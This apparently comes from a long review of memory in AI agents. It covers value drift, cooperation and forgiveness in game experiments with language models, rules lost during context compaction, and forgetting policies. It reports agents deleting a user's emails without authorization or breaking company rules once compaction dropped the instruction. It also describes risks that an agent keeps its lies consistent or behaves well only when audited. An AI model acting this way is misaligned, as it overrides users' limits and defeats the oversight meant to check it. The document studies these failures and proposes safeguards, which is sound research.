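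One way to tell whether stored text changed an agent's behavior is to remove the text and repeat the test. If the agent behaves as it did originally, the change came from the text. Restoring only the developer's instructions isn't enough. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's instructions, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original instructions without removing the memories. Measured by wording, its answers still differed from the originals about 98% as much as they had before the restoration.

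Almost any change to the context altered the wording considerably, and adding the memories to the edited instructions increased the difference only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.829 for GPT-4o-mini. The change in wording therefore doesn't mean the memories had changed the agent's values.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents rewrite their own statements of values. Twenty-five characters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, competed for water in a simulated desert. Each had a fixed original profile and an editable copy that listed its values and moral limits. One character added, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The researchers caution that such edits do not show that the agent's values or later actions changed. The simulation also doesn't force agents to respect the limits they write.

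This distinction weakens RobD's argument as applied to today's assistants. A language model acquires many tendencies from training before its memory store holds anything, and its weights don't contain a complete copy of the training text. The model doesn't need to forget its conversations to have values. The argument would apply better to an agent that has to build all its values from stored experiences, or to one whose developers keep retraining it on everything it does.

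### Settling a judgement and reopening it

RobD's remedy is to let reinforced judgements become defaults that the system can reconsider in response to explicit triggers, such as novelty or an overseer's intervention. The remedy doesn't depend on the weaker parts of his argument.

A rule with two thresholds could stop an agent from repeatedly reversing itself. Suppose its confidence that a practice is acceptable wanders between 45% and 55%. With a single threshold at 50%, it will keep adopting and dropping the practice. Adopting the practice only above 70% and dropping it only below 30% would prevent this. Thermostats avoid constantly switching on and off in much the same way. The drawback is that if confidence rises to 75% and later settles at 40%, the agent will keep a practice that it now thinks is probably wrong.

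The agent should also keep the evidence behind each default. Suppose it settles on a judgement because 30 records support it and 10 oppose it, then learns that 25 of the supporting records were copies of a single remark. Counting that remark once leaves 6 records in support and 10 against, so the agent should reopen the question. If it had kept only the conclusion and deleted the records, it couldn't make this correction. Settling works better with a complete archive, which RobD's design allows.

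Choosing the triggers is harder. A novelty detector that wrongly fires on 1% of messages, independently each time, has a 63% chance of reopening a settled question at least once in 100 messages. Reopening a question should therefore mean rechecking the evidence while the default stays in force. A trigger that responded to any forceful argument would give little protection against persuasion, which changed up to 72.7% of GPT-5's answers in Geng and colleagues' tests. But if only overseers could reopen a question, an agent might persist with a bad default that nobody had noticed, which is the danger Herd describes.

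RobD didn't report testing his proposal, but some of the drift experiments bear on parts of it. Ng and colleagues let an agent reconsider its profile only after the total importance of its new memories reached a threshold. As expected, when they raised the threshold from 40 to 80 and then to 150, the number of agents that revised their profiles fell from five to two to one out of 25. The experiment didn't measure whether the revisions were improvements. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal, which tests whether an authorized instruction can overturn an established pattern, and some models failed the test.

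A fuller test would give copies of one agent the same history and let only some of them settle their judgements. Each copy would then face a persuasive but bad argument, strong new evidence and a correction from an overseer. A good settling rule would make the agent less likely to be persuaded by the bad argument without making it slower to accept the evidence or the correction. Repeating the test with the original records deleted would show whether forgetting them made a difference.

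## Grudges, forgiveness and cooperation

An agent with stable values still has to decide how to treat someone who has wronged it. RobD predicted that gradually forgetting old offences would improve long-run cooperation, and Boyle's social argument for forgetting rests on a similar idea. Good's theorem can't settle whether forgetting helps here, because it assumes that other agents do not react to what the agent knows.

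Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version that *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes, both get €3 if they cooperate and €1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets €5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get €1 each. If they play repeatedly with no known last round, cooperation can pay, because each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

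### What one accident does

Suppose two players each intend to cooperate but defect by accident in 1% of rounds. If both follow an unforgiving rule of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever, the first accident ends their cooperation. The chance of at least one accident in a round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. In a 500-round game, they would defect in about 450 rounds.

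Tit-for-tat, the rule that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. It copes badly with accidents. If Ann and Bob both follow it and Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in the next round while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a long game, the four possible combinations of moves become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points per round.

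Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* explains that this makes it more stable than strict tit-for-tat when players make mistakes, because forgiveness stops chains of retaliation. But too much forgiveness invites cheating. Let q be the probability that a generous player cooperates after a defection. A partner could try to exploit this in two ways:

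- Defecting once and then cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner 3. Cheating doesn't pay if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
- Defecting every time earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating if q is at most 1/2.

A generous player should therefore forgive one defection in three, the highest rate that satisfies both conditions. This assumes the partner values later rounds as much as the present one. At this rate, an accidental defection leads to only two more on average.

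The table shows average payoffs per round in a long game. In the third column, both players use the same rule and each makes mistakes 1% of the time. In the last column, the partner always defects and neither player makes mistakes.

| Rule | What the player must remember | Both use the rule | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forgive | Whether anyone has ever defected | 1.03 | 1.00 |
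| Tit-for-tat | Partner's last move | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Partner's last move | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Always cooperate | Nothing | 2.99 | 0 |

The unforgiving player needs to store only one bit, a yes or no, and could still hold its grudge forever if it deleted everything else it knew about its partner. The generous player also needs one bit but earns nearly three times as much, so the harm comes from how the player responds to a defection, not from how much it remembers.

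Language models also differ in how they respond to defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that once a partner had defected a single time, OpenAI's GPT-4 always defected from then on, even if the partner later cooperated. Two other early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were especially forgiving towards partners who rarely defected.

### How a longer memory can help

A longer record can give an agent a reason to forgive. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. An honest partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and a cheat defects at random in 20%. If the agent remembers only the latest round, in which the partner defected, the odds are 20 to 1 that the partner is a cheat. If it remembers 50 rounds and this was the only defection, the odds are about 1,700 to 1 that the partner is honest.

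Longer memory can also deter cheating. Under an "all-or-none" rule, a player cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. If one player defects alone, both then defect for k rounds before cooperating again. With the payoffs above, the defector gains 2 at first and then loses 2 in each round of punishment. When k is 1, the gain equals the loss, so a player who values the future even slightly less than the present will cheat. When k is 2, the loss is 4, which deters all but quite impatient players. But the pair then loses two rounds of cooperation after each accidental defection instead of one.

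*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a simulation where players respond to a moving average of past behaviour. With a memory of one period, cooperation recovered within three periods of a violation. With a memory of five, recovery took seven periods, and with a memory of ten, it was still incomplete after 15.

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) review older studies of evolving populations and call their findings "deeply contradictory". Some studies found that strategies with longer memory are more stable and can promote cooperation even in harsh dilemmas. One example is *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, by Hilbe and colleagues (2017), in which players can respond to the last n rounds. Other studies found that long memories trap players in cycles of punishment, or that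 cooperation peaks at an intermediate memory length. In a third group, the effect depended on the temptation to defect, the type of dilemma and who interacts with whom.

Experiments with people give some evidence that shorter memories help cooperation. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated most when their working memory was limited.

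A longer memory doesn't necessarily let a player exploit a partner with a shorter one. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes strategies that respond to a partner's last n moves and can sustain full cooperation even if the partner remembers more. Generous tit-for-tat is a simple example. It responds only to the partner's last move, so the partner gains nothing from remembering what happened earlier.

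### Longer histories in language models

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this question on language models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told them to maximize their long-run payoff and to reason in writing before they chose. They also told them that there was a 99% chance of another round each time. The researchers repeated each combination three times.

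The seven models were all open models, whose weights anyone can download. They played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant gets 2 less. Cooperating means claiming 5.
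- A trust game, in which both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, but one can get 20 by cheating a partner who cooperates.

The table shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative when models saw 2 rounds and when they saw 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
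| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |

Longer histories often made results much worse. In the trust game, they cut Gemma's average payoff from 8.59 to 5.19. But having no history was usually worse than having a short one. With no history, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time in the trust game.

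Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as harmed and 10 as immune. These labels are rather loose. Mistral's three-point drop in the trust game counts as harm, while Qwen counts as immune in the same game although its cooperation dipped to 90% when it was shown ten rounds. No model was immune in every game, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen were each immune in three of the four.

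A defection stays visible for two rounds in a two-round history and for 80 rounds in an 80-round history. When Gemma could see two rounds, it sometimes cooperated after a defection to break the pattern. When it could see 80, it reasoned in round 256 that its partner consistently defected, so it should keep defecting too. That makes sense against a partner that never cooperates, but this partner was another copy of Gemma, with the same reason to defect.

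### What happened in mixed groups

Liu and colleagues also had models that saw 2 rounds of history play against copies of themselves that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the longer history cooperated less for all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 4% of the time with the longer history and 32% with the shorter one. Some of this gap may come from the players' roles. The copy with the longer history was always player 2, who has the stronger temptation to cheat in the version of the game that the researchers drew on.

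The public goods game gives all three players the same role, and its results varied more. When two copies of GPT-OSS-20B had 80 rounds of history and the third had 2, the two cooperated 5% of the time and the third 38%. Replacing one member of a short-memory group with a long-memory copy lowered the group's cooperation from 47% to 28%. Liu and colleagues describe this as distrust spreading through the group. But Llama 4 Scout cooperated 83% of the time when all three copies had short histories, 89% when one had a long history and 90% when two did. Its cooperation fell, to 46%, only when all three had long histories, and the results for that group varied widely between runs.

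### Changing what the memories contained

Long histories could have harmed cooperation simply by making the prompt longer. To test this, the researchers kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records in which both players cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those from the main test.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
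|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |

Length alone therefore can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more when given a long, invented record of good behaviour than when given a short, real one, so a long memory can support trust if its contents are good. But an agent that believed an invented record about a real cheat would lose.

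In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers compared invented histories of pure cooperation with invented histories that mixed cooperation and defection. With two real rounds, the mixed histories lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 42% to 3% and Mistral's from 52% to 29%. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout cooperated about 100% of the time with either kind of history.

### What helped some models keep cooperating

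Llama 3.3 and Qwen kept cooperating even though they mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning. They often argued that cooperating would be beneficial later. After one defection in the public goods game, Qwen wrote that contributing again could signal that cooperation was possible.

Liu and colleagues measured this by counting forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "long-term", and terms about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total in the immune combinations and 34% in the others. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the forward-looking list included phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which a model would naturally write when it had decided to cooperate.

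A training experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained Mistral on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games, including the three it hadn't trained on. But 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned partly just to cooperate. It also played against copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stop cooperating with a cheat.

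Telling the models to answer without written reasoning often helped too. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, it raised Llama 3.3's cooperation from 7% to 100%. But Gemma stopped contributing to the public good altogether, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% as the history grew from 2 rounds to 80.

### Do other experiments agree?

Hishiki and colleagues found a similar decline in a different setting. They placed 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a simulated map. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. In some runs, the agents had personality scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The table shows the percentage of agents that cooperated.

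| Past rounds remembered with each neighbour | With personalities | Without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 50.9 |

The researchers attribute the steeper fall to agents with distrustful personalities, whose defections spread distrust through the population. As memory grew, the agents also wrote about the past more negatively, even in the first 30 steps.

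The two studies differ on how much memory is too much. Three rounds were enough to ruin cooperation in Hishiki and colleagues' study, whereas models in *The Memory Curse* often did best with two or three. This may be because agents on Hishiki and colleagues' map could see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating even with no memory, which is all tit-for-tat requires.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation, using six models and the same four kinds of game. The models consistently defected when they played only once. Playing repeatedly and seeing each other's past moves could support cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when partners varied. The most effective remedies, neither of which requires an agent to forget anything, were mediators that chose moves for the players and contracts that changed the payoffs.

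Results from a few models may not apply to others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

None of these experiments tested RobD's "forgiveness function". Cutting off the history after two rounds is much cruder than letting offences fade, because it removes good behaviour along with the bad. A fair test would compare three agents: one with a full history, one whose memories of offences fade, and one with a full history and an instruction to forgive occasional defections.

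### Does forgiving require forgetting?

A player in these games forgives by cooperating again, but forgiving a person seems to involve more. Basu claims that you can't truly forgive a wrong that is still at the forefront of your mind. If a friend says he has forgiven you for missing his wedding but thinks of it whenever you are late, he doesn't seem to have fully forgiven you. People can't easily recall an injury without feeling some of the hurt again, so they may need the memory to fade before they can fully forgive.

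The usual reply is that forgiving means remembering what someone did without holding it against them. The philosopher Avishai Margalit defends a view of this kind in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002). He argues that forgiveness is closer to covering up a wrong than to blotting it out, since the forgiver disregards the wrong but need not forget it. Forgetting alone is not enough, because an agent that lost its records in a disk failure would not thereby have forgiven everyone who had cheated it.

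The two views are closer than they look. Basu distinguishes between kinds of forgetting in a way that allows a wrong to stay in an archive, away from the forefront of the mind. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) make a similar distinction for AI systems. They separate never having known something, or forgetting it exactly, from forgetting it imperfectly and from "knowing X but choosing not to act on it". On Margalit's view, forgiveness belongs in the last group.

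Today's language models are not very good at knowing something without acting on it. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the harm those memories did but didn't eliminate it. Software that kept forgiven offences out of the prompt would be more reliable. Even that might not satisfy the person who did wrong, because someone could still leak the record or use it for another purpose. Aslam and colleagues argue that people may sometimes want, and even deserve, the strongest kind of forgetting.

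An agent can also forgive someone without fully trusting them. If Ann cheated it last spring, it could deal with her again on friendly terms but ask her to pay in advance. Ann might object that this still holds the offence against her. The agent could answer that it isn't punishing her and would ask the same of anyone equally likely not to pay, but this is reasonable only if the agent also takes account of everything she has done since.

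### How a cheat exploits an agent that forgets

An agent that deletes its record of the offence can't take even this precaution. Suppose it erases its records after every deal and keeps cooperating while a cheat defects against it 20 times. With the payoffs above, the agent earns nothing and the cheat earns 100. If the agent had kept a record of the first offence and defected from then on, it would have earned 19 and the cheat 24.

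Forgetting can also damage cooperation across a population. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated tit-for-tat players who sometimes forgot a partner's last move. Tit-for-tat lost its dominance as soon as recall became imperfect, and the population ended up cooperating either half the time or not at all.

Gradual fading is safer than deletion, but a patient cheat can exploit it too. Suppose an agent halves the weight of each offence every month and stops dealing with anyone whose total reaches 2. Someone who cheats it once a month will never reach the limit, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2. A plain count of offences would reach 12 in a year. RobD's forgiveness function would let a new offence reinforce the old ones. That could catch this cheat, but only if the agent still had the old records.

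## What forgetting costs, and how a system can choose what to forget

An agent can also forget instructions that protect other people from its mistakes. Context compaction makes this a routine risk on long tasks. The summary usually focuses on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, so it may omit an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything", which is none of these.

### How compaction drops an instruction

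Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email assistant running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it, and they sent the agent a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue," that did not authorize any deletions.

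In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%).

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The summary may also have caused some of the remaining deletions by misstating the task. In one session, it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

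Wang and colleagues then put single instructions into about 100,000 tokens of chat, tool use or online research, and tested whether different compaction methods kept them. On average, 17% survived. Instructions survived more often when they came late in the history, when the user called them important, and when there was less text to compact. Some of these histories joined many separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated an early instruction as out of date. But even in real histories from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 requirements tested.

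*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents broke rules after compaction. In each of nine simulated office tasks, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did other work, and then received a request that would break the rule. Software detected violations directly from the agent's actions. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model broke the rule. Each model's figures are based on 27 attempts.

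| Model | Never given the rule | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because the summary makes the pending task look normal. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 attempts after compaction and in 10 when the rule was never stated, a difference that could be due to chance.

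The evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is much stronger. When Chen removed the rule from GLM's summaries, GLM broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put it back, GLM never broke it. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. In tests on five company rules, GLM broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's.

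Chen deliberately used short summaries, which made the problem worse. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the rules 7% of the time. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke the rules 28% of the time.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company rules, but by only 6 for safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models had learned in training to refuse many requests to break those norms, so they could do so without the rule in the context.

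A model can also lose trained refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training could weaken them even when the new examples were ordinary and harmless, which resembles catastrophic forgetting. Developers can't fix this by restoring a deleted sentence, because the refusals depend on the model's weights. They have to test the model again after each round of training and may have to retrain it to refuse.

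### Summaries of summaries

A long task may need many compactions, and each one can lose a rule. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, repeatedly compacted 20 real sets of instructions for coding agents, aiming for 50% compression each round. They used the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and told the model to keep every safety rule word for word. The share of rules that survived was 53% after one round and 10% after five. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

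A statement can also stay in memory while its meaning changes, which researchers call semantic drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says, "I like mild spicy food." One summary records that he likes spicy food, and a later one that he loves very spicy food. The assistant eventually recommends wings made with extremely hot ghost peppers.

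Lam and colleagues propose keeping the original conversation in a log that nobody can alter, and regularly correcting the summary against it. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites can add as much as T × ε. Correcting the summary every N rewrites limits the new error to about N × ε, plus any error the correction misses. If ε is 0.01, 100 rewrites could add as much as 1, but with a correction every ten rewrites the limit is about 0.1. The paper has no experiments, and the result assumes that the correction works. The method also requires the system to keep the original text.

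*CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries by compressing only the work done since the last compaction. It carries nothing forward directly from earlier summaries and relies on useful information reappearing in the agent's later work. The paper reports that this works well in coding sessions of millions of tokens. But an instruction the user gave once at the start would disappear at the second compaction if it never came up again.

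### Records that let people check an agent

Lost records also make an agent harder to supervise. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, the computer scientist Chad DeChant argues that people won't be able to watch everything an autonomous agent does, so they will have to rely on its memory of past events. If an agent helps run a power grid and a district loses electricity, engineers will want to know what the agent observed, what it did and what goal it was pursuing. Governments could also use these records to check that nobody is using a civilian system for military purposes.

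DeChant also points out that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access may be able to look up public information that its developers removed from its training data, but it can't look up its own past if the only copy is in a store that its developers control.

He gives reasons for each of the risks he lists:

- **Deception.** An agent that lies over a long period has to remember both what it did and what it told people.
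- **Unwanted retention.** Someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family.
- **Unpredictability.** A robot might see its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, miss the fact that the owner asked first, and later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some.
- **Situational awareness.** An agent could learn when safety audits usually happen and behave well only then.

DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is only a crude kind of memory, and the extra reasoning, rather than the memory, could have caused the difference.

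He proposes four principles for safer memory:

1. People should be able to interpret the agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Their format should let users separate them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent itself should not be able to edit them.

Records help supervision when people read them, but an agent can only use them to keep its lies consistent or predict an audit if it can read them itself. A log that supervisors can read and the agent can't would therefore provide much of the benefit while reducing those two risks, though it would not help with privacy. The second principle can also conflict with supervision, because a user who misused an agent could delete the evidence.

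The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with agents that revise their own notes and summaries. A compromise is to let the agent edit its working notes but not the log of what happened.

### Fading with age and disuse

If a system has to forget something, it needs a rule for choosing. The simplest forgetting policies let records fade as they get older or go unused. *Selective Forgetting* gives a typical scoring rule for a memory store that links related records:

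score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × newness

Recency halves every 90 days after the system last used the record. Newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation after the system stored it. Frequency and links measure how often the system has used the record and how many other records connect to it, both on logarithmic scales. Every 400 turns, the system deletes any record that scores below 0.10.

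Suppose an assistant holds three records about a user:

- **A safety instruction:** "Never send my medical records to anyone without asking me." The assistant stored it 5,000 turns and 360 days ago and hasn't needed it since. It has one link.
- **An old preference:** she likes aisle seats. The assistant stored this 3,000 turns ago and has used it nine times, most recently 90 days ago. It has three links.
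- **A stale fact:** the name of her former employer. The assistant stored it 2,000 turns ago and has used it 99 times, most recently today, although she changed jobs last month. It also has three links.

If frequency reaches its maximum of 1 at 99 uses and links reach theirs at 15, the weighted scores are as follows.

| Record | Recency | Frequency | Links | Newness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
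| Safety instruction | 0.022 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Old preference | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| Stale fact | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.750 |

The system deletes the safety instruction and gives the stale fact the highest score. A rule based only on age would also delete the instruction first, because it is the oldest record. So would a rule based only on frequency, because nobody has yet asked the assistant to send her medical records. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the instruction has the lowest score in every column.

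The stale fact keeps its weight because each retrieval resets the time since it was last used. Lam and colleagues describe a more adjustable curve, exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the last retrieval, η sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. If η is 30 days, a record not retrieved for 60 days keeps 24% of its weight when κ is 0.5 and 2% when κ is 2. Adjusting the curve changes how quickly the instruction fades but doesn't stop it from fading, and the employer's name still keeps its weight.

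*Selective Forgetting* tested its deletion rule on a store of 27,021 records from 500 long conversation histories. Deleting 9.8% of the records lowered the share of correct answers from 30.0% to 28.4%. This is a drop of 1.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. The experiment compared the rule only with keeping everything, so it doesn't show that the rule chose well. If each correct answer depended on a single record, deleting 9.8% at random would have lowered the score to about 27%, which is within the same range. Reddy's household agent did about as well with random deletion as with a scoring rule.

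In a separate test, a plain search through the original text answered 53.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the linked records. The difference was largest on questions about what the assistant had said earlier. The paper measured accuracy and storage but not safety. Its nine categories of record include preferences and goals but not rules.

### Deletion by past usefulness

A system can instead judge records by their results. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting examples with poor results helped some agents, as long as a reliable judge rated the results. But the medical instruction has no results to judge until someone asks for her records. The agent will then stop to ask permission, and a measure of completed tasks may count that as a failure.

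It is better to ask, as Zerhoudi and colleagues do, whether an action could become unsafe if the record were missing. They score a record by how much removing it raises the estimated risk of an action, taking the largest increase across all actions. Suppose a language model estimates a 70% chance that the assistant would send the medical records improperly without the instruction and a 5% chance with it. The instruction then scores 0.65, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system treats it as a safety rule. Her preference for aisle seats would score close to zero.

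Asking this question also helps identify safety information that isn't phrased as an order, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin." When the researchers rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements like this, an ordinary language-model classifier recognized 62% of them, and the version that estimated risk recognized 90%. About half of the safety sentences they sampled from drug labels were phrased this way.

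### Keeping instructions word for word

Once a system has identified a standing instruction, it can leave it out of compaction and copy it into the context afterwards, which engineers call pinning. Chen's pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, and none of the seven models broke them after compaction. The models didn't become too cautious either. Three of them completed 99% of permitted tasks with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was visible in the full history.

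Pinning requires software that can find the instructions. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read only the user's messages and copy any instructions into a separate list, which kept 90% to 95% of them. Another model then answered questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the instruction. It chose that answer 93% to 96% of the time with the list, but only about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, barely better than guessing. Rewriting the compaction prompt to ask for instructions worked less well than the list and kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

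Zerhoudi and colleagues' system pins whatever its classifier labels as a safety rule or a procedure. It kept 100% of the rules when it cut the text to half its length and 80% when it cut the text to a tenth. These figures overstate its performance, because the researchers counted only rules that the classifier had found. Keeping the rules also leaves less room for other information, and when the system cut the text to half, it kept only about half of the preferences and factual statements.

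These three studies measured safety directly, by checking either whether rules survived or whether agents obeyed them. A pinned list can also become outdated. "Don't act until I tell you to" should stop applying once the user says "go ahead", so the software needs a way to remove instructions as well as add them.

### Replacing contradicted records

Pinning would preserve the medical instruction but wouldn't stop the system from using the former employer. To prevent that, the system has to recognize that a newer record has replaced the old one. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that does this while keeping every original observation in an archive. For each question, it builds a small set of facts.

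When someone asks a question, a language model reads the stored history and picks out the relevant facts. It labels each one with a subject, a relation and a scope, such as the user, her employer and her main job. If two facts have the same label, the newer one replaces the older one for questions about the present. A fact about where the new employer is based has a different label, so it stays available. If someone asks where she used to work, the system can retrieve the old fact.

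The researchers switched off parts of the system to test their effect. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The first column covers 86 questions about a long conversation, the second covers 78 about facts that had changed, and the third covers 100 that required combining several facts.

| Version | Conversation | Changed facts | Combined facts |
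|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Replaced facts stay in use | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| Facts chosen before seeing the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| Replaced facts can't return | 88.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 |

Every version had the same archive, so the 23-to-33-point benefit from forgetting came entirely from limiting what influenced the answer. The second-largest loss came from choosing the facts before seeing the question, as memory extraction normally does.

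The full system also beat two other memory systems, ACE and ReasoningBank, by between 1 and 26 percentage points with all four models the researchers tried. Both were designed to accumulate lessons from experience. A plain search with dates might have been harder to beat, but the main test didn't include one. The same family of models selected the facts, wrote the answers and judged two of the three sets. The study measured accuracy, not safety. Its method may also be slow and expensive, because a model has to reread the stored history for each question.

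### When the system misjudges what is out of date

Replacement works only if the system can tell which facts are current. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested what happens when it can't. The study used invented facts about people, with about ten memories for each question, and labelled every memory, for example as "current" or "superseded". One version of the memory kept everything without the labels, another kept everything with them, and a third removed the memories labelled as out of date.

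With perfect labels, removing outdated memories raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini and by slightly more for two Claude models. Vinayaka then replaced some labels with random wrong ones. At the highest error rate, removal lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for all three models. Removal neither helped nor hurt when 67% to 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

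Removing a current fact did more harm than keeping an outdated one. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, filtering still raised accuracy by 18.0 points when it wrongly kept 20% of outdated facts, but by only 4.7 points when it wrongly removed 20% of current facts.

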